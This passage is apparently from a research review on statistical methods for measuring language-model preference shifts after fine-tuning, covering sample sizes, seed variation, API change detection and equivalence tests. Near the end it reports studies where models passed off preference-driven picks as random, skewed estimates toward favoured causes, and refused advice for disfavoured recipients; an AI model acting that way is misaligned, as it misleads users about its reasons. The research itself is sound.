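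The claim should include the training recipe as well as the data. One set of runs can support the claim that "this dataset raises the preference for proofreading under rank-8 LoRA." Without "under rank-8 LoRA", the claim would need runs under other recipes too, and a null result at one rank is only weak evidence about other ranks.

### What varies between training runs

A training seed usually controls the order of the examples and the starting values of any new weights. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) used three seeds to study biases in models' decisions. It says that comparisons across seeds are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive.

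Results can vary widely between training runs that differ only in their random seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model three times with different seeds, and its accuracy varied by 7.7 percentage points, more than the effect of any change to the data or recipe in the study. The comparison took one extra training run, and it led the researchers to overturn five conclusions they had already written down. The model's written reasoning stayed entirely in Greek in all three runs, and its average length varied only from 132 to 152 words, but the share of replies without the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. Because one behaviour can be stable across seeds while another varies widely, a researcher has to measure the variation in the preference itself.

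A few runs per group are enough when the effect is large. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) fine-tuned the small model GPT-2 on text that strengthened a grammatical preference, using five seeds, and trained five control models. The preference score rose by 0.66 to 0.84 in the treated runs and changed by −0.02 to 0.06 in the controls. Given this variation between runs, five runs per group could reliably detect a difference of about 0.11, less than a sixth of the observed difference.

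The claim also determines what counts as a new run. Van der Weijden and colleagues changed the training seed five times but used the same 10,000 examples each time, so their intervals apply only to that dataset. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* found that generating new data from the same teacher changed the result much more than changing the training seed did. A claim about what a certain kind of teacher passes on therefore requires new data for every run.

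Kaplan recommends a null test, in which two samples of answers from the same model should show no difference. This is a good check on the questions and scoring, but it doesn't measure variation between training runs. For a claim about the effect of training data, the equivalent test is to compare control runs with one another.

### Fixing the smallest shift that matters

Before collecting the main data, the researcher should decide the smallest shift the study must be able to detect. The number of answers required grows with the inverse square of the shift, so detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many answers. Choosing this threshold afterwards leaves the researcher too much freedom, as the conflicting counts of "value drift" in the study by Bhatia and colleagues showed. Without a threshold, researchers can report a trivial shift as a discovery if the study is very large, or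 report no change despite a serious shift if it is very small. Showing that a shift is too small to matter needs an equivalence test, which requires the same threshold.

A study that is too small also exaggerates the shifts it finds. With 100 answers from each model and rates near 50%, a difference must reach about 14 points to be significant. If the true shift is five points, every significant estimate will either be at least about 2.8 times the true size or point in the wrong direction.

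The threshold should come from the consequences. In the invented case, 0.2 logits is a reasonable choice because shifts of that size would add up over several releases. Its effect in percentage points depends on the starting rate. If p₁ and p₂ are the choice rates before and after, and all the answers are independent, the number needed from each model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

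The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the shift.

| Rate before | Rate after a shift of 0.2 logits | Change (points) | Answers needed per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55.0% | 5.0 | about 1,560 |
| 80% | 83.0% | 3.0 | about 2,600 |
| 95% | 95.9% | 0.9 | about 9,000 |

Answers at 95% have about a sixth of the variance of answers at 50%, but the squared change is 33 times smaller, so near-even pairs are the most informative about a shift of a given size in logits.

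Experiments on other influences show the same pattern. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, asked twelve models for yes-or-no judgements after a conversation of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" answers. Judgements shifted about twice as much on items where a model had been undecided as on items where it had always given the same answer. This influence of earlier answers is also a reason to put each forced choice in a fresh conversation.

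### Getting more from the same answers

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out the statistical tools that many later studies of language models use. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. Each score is the model's average for that question plus random variation in the answer. How much each of these two parts varies determines which improvements to the study are worth making.

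The easiest improvement is to give both models the same items and analyse the difference on each one. This removes any bias that an item produces in both models. Suppose choice rates vary between items with a standard deviation of 20 points, but the shift varies with a standard deviation of only 10. If each model got a different set of 50 items, the choice of items alone would give the comparison a standard error of 4.0 points. Using the same 50 items for both would reduce this to 1.4 points.

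Sampling several answers to each question reduces the part of the variance that comes from randomness in the model's answers. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Sampling two answers per question instead of one then cuts the variance of the average by a third, and sampling four cuts it by half. More answers can never cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest of the variance comes from differences between questions.

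Wang found across many tests that, at ordinary temperatures, random variation in the answers usually adds more noise to the measured difference between two models than the choice of questions does. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models scoring near 50% must differ by about 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Pairing lowers this to about 8 points, and pairing with averages over many answers lowers it to about 2 to 4. All of Wang's data came from tests with correct answers, but preference items with a nearly even split should benefit at least as much from averaging, because the variance of a single answer is greatest at 50%.

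Each repeated answer has to be newly generated. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found that the service relaying requests had returned a stored copy of an earlier response for 99.8% of the repeats. Missing this would have made the models look almost perfectly consistent.

When a model answers without reasoning first, Miller recommends reading the next-token probabilities instead of sampling repeated answers.

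Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. At temperature 0, a question with a 60% chance of a correct answer scores 100%, so the noise within questions turns into larger differences between them. In one of Miller's examples, this triples the variance that remains after unlimited repetition, and in another it moves the average from 67% to 75%. Temperature 0 also makes the size of a preference change hard to interpret, because it depends on how the utility gaps between options are spread. A shift of 0.2 logits flips 10% of the choices if the gaps in a set of pairs are spread evenly between −1 and 1 logit, but 20% if they are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. At temperature 1, the same shift produces a change of just under five percentage points in both sets.

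Standard errors also have to account for related questions. In DROP, a reading test, many questions concern the same passage, and Miller found that treating them as independent made the standard error about three times too small. On a mathematics test with each problem in ten languages, it was nearly two times too small. Clustered standard errors correct this by treating each group of related questions as a unit. Kaplan wrote six paraphrases of each question in a set of thirty, and so counted thirty independent units, not 180.

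The design effect gives a quick estimate of how much information the clusters cost. If each cluster has c observations with a correlation of ρ, the sample is worth as much as an independent one that is smaller by a factor of

1 + (c − 1) × ρ.

Temkit had 8,387 observations on 63 items, or about 133 per item. The correlation between observations on the same item was only 0.066, but with that many observations per item it inflates the variance by a factor of 9.7, so the data were as informative as about 870 independent observations. In a test of task preferences, pairs that share a task are also correlated. If each of twenty proofreading tasks appears in 25 pairs, the 500 pairs contain only twenty samples of proofreading, and the analysis behind any claim about proofreading in general should cluster by task.

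Later work has made these methods easier to use and shown when they fail. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free Python package for paired tests, clustered intervals and sample-size calculations. In a demonstration that ranked nine models, three of the eight gaps between neighbours were not significant, even with 14,042 questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns that the usual error bars, which assume normally distributed averages, are often much too narrow with fewer than a few hundred data points. It recommends Bayesian intervals and other small-sample methods instead.

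Some studies now report the smallest effect they could have detected. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports it for paired decisions, with 766 to 2,500 pairs of inputs in its final stage, and the smallest biases it found were 1.5 to 2.2 points. A preference study with 2,500 near-even pairs and one sampled answer from each model could detect only shifts of about 4 points or more. It is less sensitive because two independent answers to an even choice disagree half the time by chance, while paired decisions that mostly agree can reveal smaller effects.

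### Items, answers and runs in one formula

Miller's sample-size formula covers questions and answers. A claim about training data also needs a term for training runs. For a comparison between a treated arm and a control arm, each consisting of R runs,

SE² = t²/J + 2v/(JKR) + 2r²/R.

J is the number of independent items, and K is the number of answers each model gives to each item. The standard deviation of the shift across items is t, the variance of a single answer is v, and the standard deviation between runs of the same recipe is r. The minimum detectable shift is 2.8 (1.96 + 0.84) standard errors. If the conclusion should also hold for new wordings, the standard error needs a separate term for wording, as in the earlier calculation that split the error by source.

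For a claim about two particular checkpoints, R is 1 and the last term disappears. The table assumes t is 10 points, between the spreads of about 6 and 17 points in the paraphrase study, and v is 0.25, its value when choices are split evenly. Each model gives 5,000 answers in every row. The last column shows what a study could detect by using token probabilities on the same items.

| Items | Answers per item | Minimum detectable shift (points) | With token probabilities |
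|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 9.3 | 8.9 |
| 50 | 100 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| 500 | 10 | 3.1 | 1.3 |

A study with ten items cannot detect the hypothetical five-point shift, however many answers the models give. Even the detectable shift of 9.3 points is optimistic, because the normal approximation is poor with so few items. Fifty items are just enough. Beyond 500, adding items helps little unless the researcher also collects more answers, since 5,000 items with one answer each would lower the detectable shift only to 2.8 points.

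Reversing the calculation gives the number of items needed to detect a five-point shift. With one answer per item, the study needs about 1,600 items, or 1,600 answers from each model. With ten answers per item, it needs about 190 items and 1,900 answers per model, and with a hundred, about 47 items and 4,700 answers. Ten answers per item is a good compromise when writing items costs more than running the model.

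The run term can greatly increase the minimum detectable shift. Suppose r is 3 points, which is less than the roughly 4.5 points implied by the accuracy scores in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*. With one run per arm, run variation alone puts the minimum detectable shift at 11.9 points, and adding items or answers cannot lower it. If a study with 500 items and 5,000 answers per model ignored this term, it would find a significant difference between two control models trained with the same recipe about 62% of the time.

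A claim about training data needs more training runs, not more items, because a training seed affects many items together. Wang distinguishes this randomness from the randomness in separate answers, which is independent from question to question. Anand found a similar problem in tests scored by a language model. When one judge favours particular systems, adding test items only measures that favouritism more precisely, and the remedy is to add judges.

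With six runs per arm, the formula gives a lower floor of 4.8 points. This is still optimistic, because the multiplier of 2.8 assumes that the researcher knows r. With only a few runs, the researcher has to estimate r from the same data, and a t-test accounts for the extra uncertainty by using a larger multiplier.

| Runs per arm | Floor by the formula (points) | Floor with a t-test (points) |
|---|---|---|
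| 1 | 11.9 | cannot be calculated |
| 2 | 8.4 | 17.0 |
| 3 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 6 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 3.8 | 4.0 |

A study with three seeds, a common choice in the studies above, would therefore miss most five-point shifts if runs varied by 3 points. With one run per arm, the researcher cannot estimate the variation and would have to take a value of r from other experiments.

Sometimes there is only one treated model, because the developer has already trained it and training another would be too expensive. With r at 3 points, even an unlimited number of extra control runs would lower the floor only from 11.9 points to 8.4, because the single treated run could still be unusual.

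In the invented case, a study with eight runs per arm and 500 items, each answered four times (twice in each order), would have a minimum detectable shift of about 5.0 points. Each model would give 2,000 answers, fewer than half as many as in the table of single checkpoints, and the computing time saved can go toward training. Small models can be trained quickly. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, generating the data, fine-tuning and testing took just under an hour per experiment on one GPU, so sixteen such runs would take less than a day.

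The least certain input is usually r. With three pilot runs, the true value could be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. A cautious researcher will plan for a larger r than the pilot suggests, then recalculate the minimum detectable shift from the variation in the finished runs.

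## Testing for a change and reading the result

Once both versions of the model have answered, the joint equation gives an estimated shift for proofreading and its standard error. This estimate covers only the change the researcher planned to look for. It is also worth testing whether the model has changed at all, whether its choices between pairs have changed in any way, and which items changed.

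### Has the model changed at all?

Testing for a change can be useful even though fine-tuning is known to change a model, because many models run on another company's servers, and that company may alter the model or the software around it during a study. If the baseline answers date from January and the fine-tuned model's answers from March, such a change could look like an effect of fine-tuning.

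*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tests for a change by comparing two samples of text generated with the same prompts and settings. One comes from a trusted reference, such as the published model or the same service at an earlier date, and the other comes from the service under test. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the test counts the positions where both have the same token. If answers match better within each sample than between the two, the models' outputs differ. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against alterations such as storing the model's weights less precisely. It flagged 11 of 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024.

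Log-probability tracking is much cheaper. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" several times, ask for one token in reply, and record the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. Their measure of change is

S = average over tokens of |mean log-probability before − mean log-probability after|.

Computing noise makes the log-probabilities fluctuate, so S is above zero even if nothing has changed. A permutation test shows how large S would be by chance. The program pools the replies from both dates, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculates S. It repeats this many times, and the p-value is the share of random splits that give an S at least as large as the observed one.

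To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered copies of each of five small open models by fine-tuning them, deleting weights or adding noise. The table gives the probability that an altered copy scores higher than an unaltered one (0.5 is no better than guessing), and the cost of hourly checks for a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Method | Probability of ranking the altered copy higher | Cost per year |
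|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The confidence intervals for the first two methods overlap, so it is uncertain whether one is more accurate, but their costs differ greatly. Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning on one example.

Only some services reveal token probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, get similar sensitivity from the answers alone by using prompts where the two most likely tokens are almost tied. At temperature 0, a tiny change in the model can break such a tie. With five of these prompts and three answers to each, the method scored 0.87 on models fine-tuned for a single step. Near-even pairs are useful in a preference test for a similar reason, but a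 broken tie shows only that something changed and not by how much.

LoRA fine-tuning was hard to detect with every method in the 2025 comparison. One step of full fine-tuning moved the weights of a small Qwen model about 3,000 times as far as one LoRA step, and about as far as 256 LoRA steps. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to the limited number of directions in which LoRA can change a model. They also used the same very low learning rate for both methods, which probably contributed because LoRA often needs a higher one. LoRA can still leave visible traces. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) reports a classifier that identified the subject area of the training data for 23 of 36 LoRA models from their generated text alone.

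### Why a detected change may not be a preference shift

These detectors respond to any difference in output. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on code and detected the change from its continuations of unrelated Wikipedia passages. New hardware, a hidden instruction or a different writing style can also trigger a detector, even if the model's preferences stay the same.

Even a detector built from multiple-choice questions can flag an unchanged model when only its settings differ. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked a model to pick from short lists of letters, numbers or colours, fifty times for each of five questions, and compared the answers with a stored record. The method reliably distinguished 16 models from one another, but changing a model's settings could also make it fail the test, and for some models a minor change was enough.

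A detector is therefore most useful for checking that a comparison is fair. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 commercial endpoints (an endpoint is one model as offered by one provider) for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. That is 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, which would give an endpoint roughly a one in three chance of changing within six months. The researcher can run a detector on each version at the start and end of data collection. Alternating requests between the two versions also helps, because a change at the provider would then affect both.

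### Have the pairwise choices changed?

The next test uses the forced choices themselves, but without a scaling model. Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, test whether two sets of paired choices could have come from the same table of choice rates. Suppose each version of the model answers every pair k times, and one option of a pair wins X times before fine-tuning and Y times after. The test statistic is

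T = sum over pairs of [ (X(X − 1) + Y(Y − 1)) / (2(k − 1)) − XY/k ].

If the true choice rates for a pair are p and q, that pair contributes k(p − q)²/2 to T on average. The average of T is therefore zero when nothing has changed, and a change in either direction increases it.

The permutation test has three steps:

1. Calculate T from the real answers.
2. For each pair, pool the 2k answers, deal k of them at random to each version, and recalculate T. Repeat this several thousand times.
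3. Take as the p-value the share of random deals that gave a T at least as large as the real one.

The two orders of a pair should count as separate pairs, so that a preference for one letter is not mixed up with a preference for one task. Rastogi and colleagues allow for this because, in sports, a home match against a team is different from an away match. Different wordings should also count separately, so the program should shuffle answers only within one combination of pair, order and wording.

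Their main result gives the amount of data the test needs. It detects a difference of size ε if k is at least 2 and

k ≥ c / (Nε²).

N is the number of options, and k is the number of answers to each pair from each version. ε is the root-mean-square difference between the two tables of choice rates, and c is a fixed constant. (Rastogi and colleagues write d for the number of options, but here d already stands for the shift in proofreading.) "Detects" means that the probabilities of a false alarm and of a miss add up to at most one third. The theorem does not give a value for c, so a researcher cannot use the formula to calculate how many answers a study needs, but it does show how that number grows. Halving ε quadruples the number of answers needed. Doubling the number of options halves the answers needed per pair, but there are four times as many pairs, so the total doubles.

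The test needs at least two answers per pair from each model. Two models that choose between the options with equal probability will agree on about half the pairs, and so will two models with firm but unrelated preferences. Rastogi and colleagues prove that, with only one answer per pair from each model, no test can tell these cases apart without further assumptions.

In real data from a crowdsourcing site, some people compared items directly and others rated them. The test found that the direct choices differed significantly from choices inferred from the ratings (p = 0.003), which is another reason not to treat ratings and forced choices as interchangeable. However, the shuffling treated each answer as independent, even though most workers gave several. In four European football leagues, the test found no significant change in the teams' relative strength between two seasons (p = 0.971).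 Each pair of teams met only twice a season, so the test had little chance of detecting a modest change.

### What assuming a scaling model gains

Assuming that choices follow a Bradley–Terry or Thurstonian model might reduce the data needed, but Rastogi and colleagues could not settle whether it does. They prove that, without this assumption, no test can improve on theirs by more than a constant factor. The assumption lowers the theoretical minimum for k by a factor of √N, which is ten for 100 options, but they did not find a test that reaches this minimum. In simulations, their test had the same power whether or not the choices followed a Bradley–Terry model.

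Naming the expected change in advance helps far more. Suppose a study has 500 near-even pairs, half of which include proofreading, and each version of the model answers each pair ten times. Suppose also that fine-tuning makes the model choose proofreading five percentage points more often. The general test would detect this only about 11% of the time, because it adds up the noise from all 500 pairs. Comparing how often the two versions choose proofreading on the 250 relevant pairs would detect it about 94% of the time. This comparison doesn't need a scaling model, though one is still useful for separating the shift from changes in sharpness and position bias.

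The general test can find changes that nobody predicted, including ones that cancel out in an average. If the model's preference for medical proofreading rose and its preference for legal proofreading fell by the same amount, the comparison of percentages would show no change. A study should therefore use a test for the named shift as its main test and the general test to check for unexpected changes.

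A researcher can also test whether a scaling model fits the data. Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, developed a test for a broad family of scaling models that includes Bradley–Terry. When every pair of options has been compared, adding options and answers reduces the smallest misfit this test can detect at the same rate as it reduces the smallest change Rastogi's test can detect. Data too sparse to reveal a small change will therefore often be too sparse to reveal a small misfit.

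### Which items changed?

Clinical psychologists have long had to decide whether one patient has really improved or has just had a better day. In 1991, Neil Jacobson and Paula Truax proposed the reliable change index, which divides the change in a score by the error expected from the test:

index = (score after − score before) / √(SEM₁² + SEM₂²).

The standard error of measurement (SEM) is the test's typical error on one occasion. It equals the standard deviation of the scores multiplied by √(1 − reliability). An index above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as a reliable change.

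*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) applied the index to language models, with questions in place of patients. It compared the accuracy, rather than the preferences, of Llama 3 with 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with 3. Each model answered 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times. Overall accuracy rose by only 1.6 points for Llama and 2.8 for Qwen, but accuracy on individual questions moved much more, in both directions. After Cacioli removed the questions that both versions always got right or always got wrong, Qwen had reliably improved on 47% of the remaining questions and reliably deteriorated on 39%.

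For the Llama pair, Cacioli compared the index with the usual practice of scoring one answer per question at temperature 0. Single-answer scoring missed 179 of the 425 reliably changed questions, or 42%. It also flagged 329 questions as changed, of which 83 (25%) had not changed reliably.

The 42% is a rough figure. The paper gives two different totals for the reliably changed Llama questions, 426 and 591, and its cut-off was too low for questions of middling difficulty. A change of two answers in ten counted as reliable, but if a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly both before and after an update, its score will change by at least that much about half the time. The cut-off was this low because the formula uses one average error for all questions, and Llama 3 was either always right or always wrong on 72% of them. The Qwen result is more trustworthy, since half of its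 reliably changed questions moved by 90 points or more.

A preference study relies on near-even pairs, where sampling noise is greatest, so it should use each item's own error:

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the choice rates before and after fine-tuning, and n is the number of answers from each version. To count as reliably changed, a near-even item has to change by about 44 points with ten answers, and by the 14 points calculated earlier even with 100. Sampled answers can therefore identify items that changed drastically, but not the individual items behind a five-point shift. Token probabilities are much better for identifying those.

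The reliable change index shows whether an item changed at all, while the differential item functioning (DIF) flags described earlier show whether it changed by more or less than the common shift. If every proofreading task gained 0.2 logits, a precise enough index would mark all of them, and the DIF method would mark none.

### When a study runs many tests

With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Quick probes often have this problem because they typically cover many topics, and researchers discuss whichever ones moved. The study of models that claim to be conscious, for example, covered twenty preferences. Those tests were probably related, which makes them less likely to produce any false alarms, but when false alarms do occur, several tend to occur together.

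Holm's method keeps the probability of any false alarm at or below 5%, regardless of how the tests are related. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 20 tests, the smallest must be at most 0.05/20 to be significant, the next at most 0.05/19, and so on. When a p-value exceeds its threshold, the researcher stops and treats that result and all the remaining ones as not significant.

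The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of flagged changes that are false (the false discovery rate). The researcher compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 × 1/20, the next with 0.05 × 2/20, and so on, then finds the largest p-value that is within its limit. That result and all those with smaller p-values count as changes.

The table shows the six smallest p-values from an invented study with 20 tests. The other 14 are all above 0.05.

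| p-value | Holm's limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.002 | 0.0026 | 0.0050 |
| 0.006 | 0.0028 | 0.0075 |
| 0.009 | 0.0029 | 0.0100 |
| 0.012 | 0.0031 | 0.0125 |
| 0.030 | 0.0033 | 0.0150 |

Six results are significant without a correction, five with Benjamini–Hochberg and two with Holm. Holm suits a short list of claims that must each be reliable on their own, such as "fine-tuning did not affect these four safety preferences but did affect this one". Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search through a hundred tasks for some to examine further, where a few false positives do little harm. Its guarantee on the false discovery rate holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence, but it may not hold for scores with a fixed total, because a gain in one category then has to be offset by losses in others.

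A researcher who only wants to know whether anything changed can combine the p-values into one. Miao and colleagues do this with a formula that gives most weight to the smallest p-values. One p-value of 0.01 and four of 0.5 combine to about 0.05, so a single strong result counts for much less when the other four show no sign of a change.

Checking the results repeatedly while the answers come in is also multiple testing. A researcher who tests after each of five equal batches and stops at the first significant result has about a 14% chance of a false alarm. The simplest remedy is to set the number of answers in advance.

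*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He et al., 2024) offers an alternative for continuous monitoring. Its method measures the evidence by the money held by an imaginary gambler, who starts with one unit and bets that the two models' behaviour differs. If their behaviour is the same, no betting strategy can be expected to make a profit, and the probability that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. The researcher can therefore check the result after every batch and declare a change when the money reaches 20 units. In tests on toxic language, a few hundred prompts were often enough to detect that fine-tuning had removed a model's safety training.

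### Showing that a shift is too small to matter

Showing that any shift is too small to matter requires an equivalence test. The usual test assumes there is no shift, but an equivalence test assumes the shift is at least as large as the threshold and rejects that assumption only if there is enough evidence that the shift is smaller.

With a threshold of five points, the researcher runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for whether the shift is below +5 points and the other for whether it is above −5. If both succeed, the researcher can rule out a shift of five points or more in either direction. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval, which leaves 5% at each end, lies entirely between −5 and +5. The usual test for a shift checks whether the 95% interval excludes zero.

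Here are three invented results, in percentage points.

| Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.1 | −0.2 to 4.2 | 0.2 to 3.8 | No shift shown, and five points ruled out |
| 2.0 | 3.3 | −4.5 to 8.5 | −3.4 to 7.4 | Undecided |
| 4.0 | 1.1 | 1.8 to 6.2 | 2.2 to 5.8 | A shift shown, but its importance undecided |

The first two studies have the same estimate, and neither result is significant. But the first is good evidence that fine-tuning did no harm worth worrying about, while the second could have missed a shift of seven points. A paper that reported only "no significant change" would hide this difference. The third study clearly found a shift, but the shift could be smaller or larger than five points, so a developer who would act only on a shift of at least five points needs more data.

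A very precise study can show that a shift is real but too small to matter. For example, if the smallest shift that matters is 5, an estimate of 2.0 with a standard error of 0.5 has a 95% interval from 1.0 to 3.0, which excludes both zero and 5.

Ruling out a shift of a given size takes about as much data as detecting one. A study with an 80% chance of detecting a true five-point shift has about a 75% chance of ruling one out if the true shift is zero. If the true shift is two points, ruling out a five-point shift takes about twice as many answers as it would if there were no shift. Like any other test on two checkpoints, an equivalence test can rule out such a shift in the fine-tuned model tested, but it can't show that the dataset wouldn't cause one in another training run.

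The test by Richter and colleagues also has a tolerance, but it makes the opposite assumption, that the change is within the tolerance. It raises an alarm when the data show that the change is larger, so the absence of an alarm is not evidence that the change is small. A test of this kind with a five-point tolerance would raise no alarm for any of the three invented results, including the undecided one.

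They also suggest choosing the tolerance by measuring how much a harmless change moves the behaviour. In one experiment, they set it to the difference between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings. All five versions fine-tuned on unrelated tasks exceeded it. This method is reasonable when nobody knows what size of change would matter. If the consequences are known, basing the tolerance on them is better, because a shift can be larger than ordinary variation and still be unimportant.

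### What a report should state

A reader needs the following to judge a measured preference shift:

- the claim, and whether it covers two particular checkpoints, a training recipe or a kind of training data;
- the exact models, the fine-tuning settings, and what the control model shared with the treated one;
- the client, hidden instructions, temperature and reasoning setting, with the dates of data collection and any check that the service stayed the same;
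- the numbers of items, wordings, answers per item and training runs, and the smallest shift the study could detect;
- the smallest shift that would matter, the main test, the pairs and the anchor items, with a note of anything the researcher chose after seeing the results;
- the estimated shift in logits and in percentage points, with a confidence interval and the sources of error it includes;
- sharpness, position bias, lock rate, ties and refusals for each version;
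- how well a single scale predicted held-out choices before and after fine-tuning;
- the shift under each wording and against each rival category, and the estimate with and without flagged items;
- the number of tests, including unsuccessful ones, and the correction for multiple testing;
- the result of the equivalence test, especially if the report says that nothing changed;
- the full prompts and answers, so that others can check the scoring.

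## Checking a measured shift against what the model does

A study can pass every check described so far and still measure only how a model answers forced-choice questions. A developer who reads that a model's preference for proofreading rose by 0.2 logits will probably want to know whether the model now treats users differently, for example by suggesting proofreading unprompted or doing it more carefully. Even a very precise scale can't show this, and the evidence from other preferences is mixed.

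### Choices that a model has to act on

Wang and colleagues measured behaviour more directly than most researchers by having twenty models start work on the tasks they chose. In one experiment, the model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same job, such as converting 20 temperatures or 40. In another, it chose which of two questions to answer, drawn from 180 real Quora questions and 20 synthetic ones. In a third, it chose between two assignments from GDPval, a collection of professional tasks from 44 occupations.

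The models avoided tedium. At the same output length, they generally chose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. They preferred explaining concepts to recommending products or making ethical judgements, and preferred technical and scientific work to real estate. They also avoided questions whose honest answer the user would probably not welcome, by about 1.8 logits, and obscene questions, by about 2.7 logits. These last two preferences are roughly nine and thirteen times the size of the invented shift.

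Wang and colleagues let models write whatever they liked, then used a language model to generate questions that would elicit similar text. Nearly every model's favourite questions were these synthetic ones, which the paper calls "leisure" questions. The models' choices therefore matched what they did when nobody gave them options, which is some evidence that a forced choice can reflect a wider tendency. But the models also preferred well-written questions, and a language model wrote the leisure questions while people wrote the rest, so the models may have been choosing the wording as much as the subject. What the models did freely also depended on the setting. Of 400 free essays, 336 were contemplative, but when they had web search and a command line, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned towards mathematical visualisations and GPT 5.4 read astronomy news.

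The study has other limits. Language models labelled the questions, and their labels agreed only moderately, so a preference attributed to one feature may belong to another. All the prompts were in English. Wang and colleagues had no access to the models from before assistant training, so they couldn't trace where a preference came from. They cut off the GDPval answers after 300 tokens to save money, although the models had no information about this limit when they chose. For a developer worried about side effects, the main gap is that the results cover which task a model picks but not how well it then does it.

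### From preferences to advice and quality

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute measured five models' preferences among 72 possible donation recipients, then observed the models in separate conversations. The preferences predicted which recipients the models advised users to support, with rank correlations from 0.94 to 0.98. The models also more often refused to give this advice when it involved recipients they preferred less.

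In a test of work quality, a correct answer to a reading question would earn money for a recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear difference. In one of the models with a significant effect, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred. Longer tasks with tools showed no effect, but that part of the study was too small to detect a slight one.

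The correlations between preferences and advice are weaker evidence than they look. Asking a model which recipient it prefers is almost the same as asking it which one a user should support, and both sets of answers came from pairwise choices.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested whether a model's preferences affect the quality of its work, using a design that could distinguish a real absence of an effect from a test too insensitive to detect one. It fitted utilities for seven models, and these predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. They wrote each text twice, once after a prompt promising that winning would fund an outcome from the top third of the model's ranking, and once after a prompt promising an outcome from the bottom third. Three language models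 compared the quality of 8,400 such pairs without seeing the promised outcomes.

If the preferences motivated the models, texts written for preferred outcomes should have won clearly more than half the comparisons. They won 51.2%, with a 95% interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. Other changes to the prompt had much larger effects.

| First version of the prompt | Second version | Wins for the first |
|---|---|---|
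| Highly ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Appeal to make a strong effort | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The appeal for effort improved quality in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, so the judges could detect differences in quality on these tasks. The result stayed the same when the gaps in utility were larger and when the models could reason before writing their essays.

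The upper end of the interval is a 3.6-point change in win rate between the bottom and top thirds of the ranking. If those thirds are about 2 logits apart and the effect is proportional, a shift of 0.2 logits would change the win rate by at most 0.36 points. Detecting a change that small would take about 150,000 comparisons. Measuring the quality of the model's work is therefore a poor way to check for this hypothetical shift, even if preferences affect quality slightly.

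Preferences show up more easily when a task leaves room for judgement. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold or, in a matching prompt, below it. Most models' estimates leaned towards the side that helped the good cause. In another test, the user asked for a random pick between two leisure activities. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models more often picked activities they had rated highly in a separate conversation, and mostly presented the pick as random. Preferences can affect effort too, as models in a smaller experiment tried harder to complete a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

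Prices can show how strong a preference is in practice. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, let three Claude models explore four virtual rooms of letters, including one room with letters on topics the model had said it would like to discuss. In later sessions, they charged the model the most to enter that room, or paid it the most to enter a room of hostile letters.

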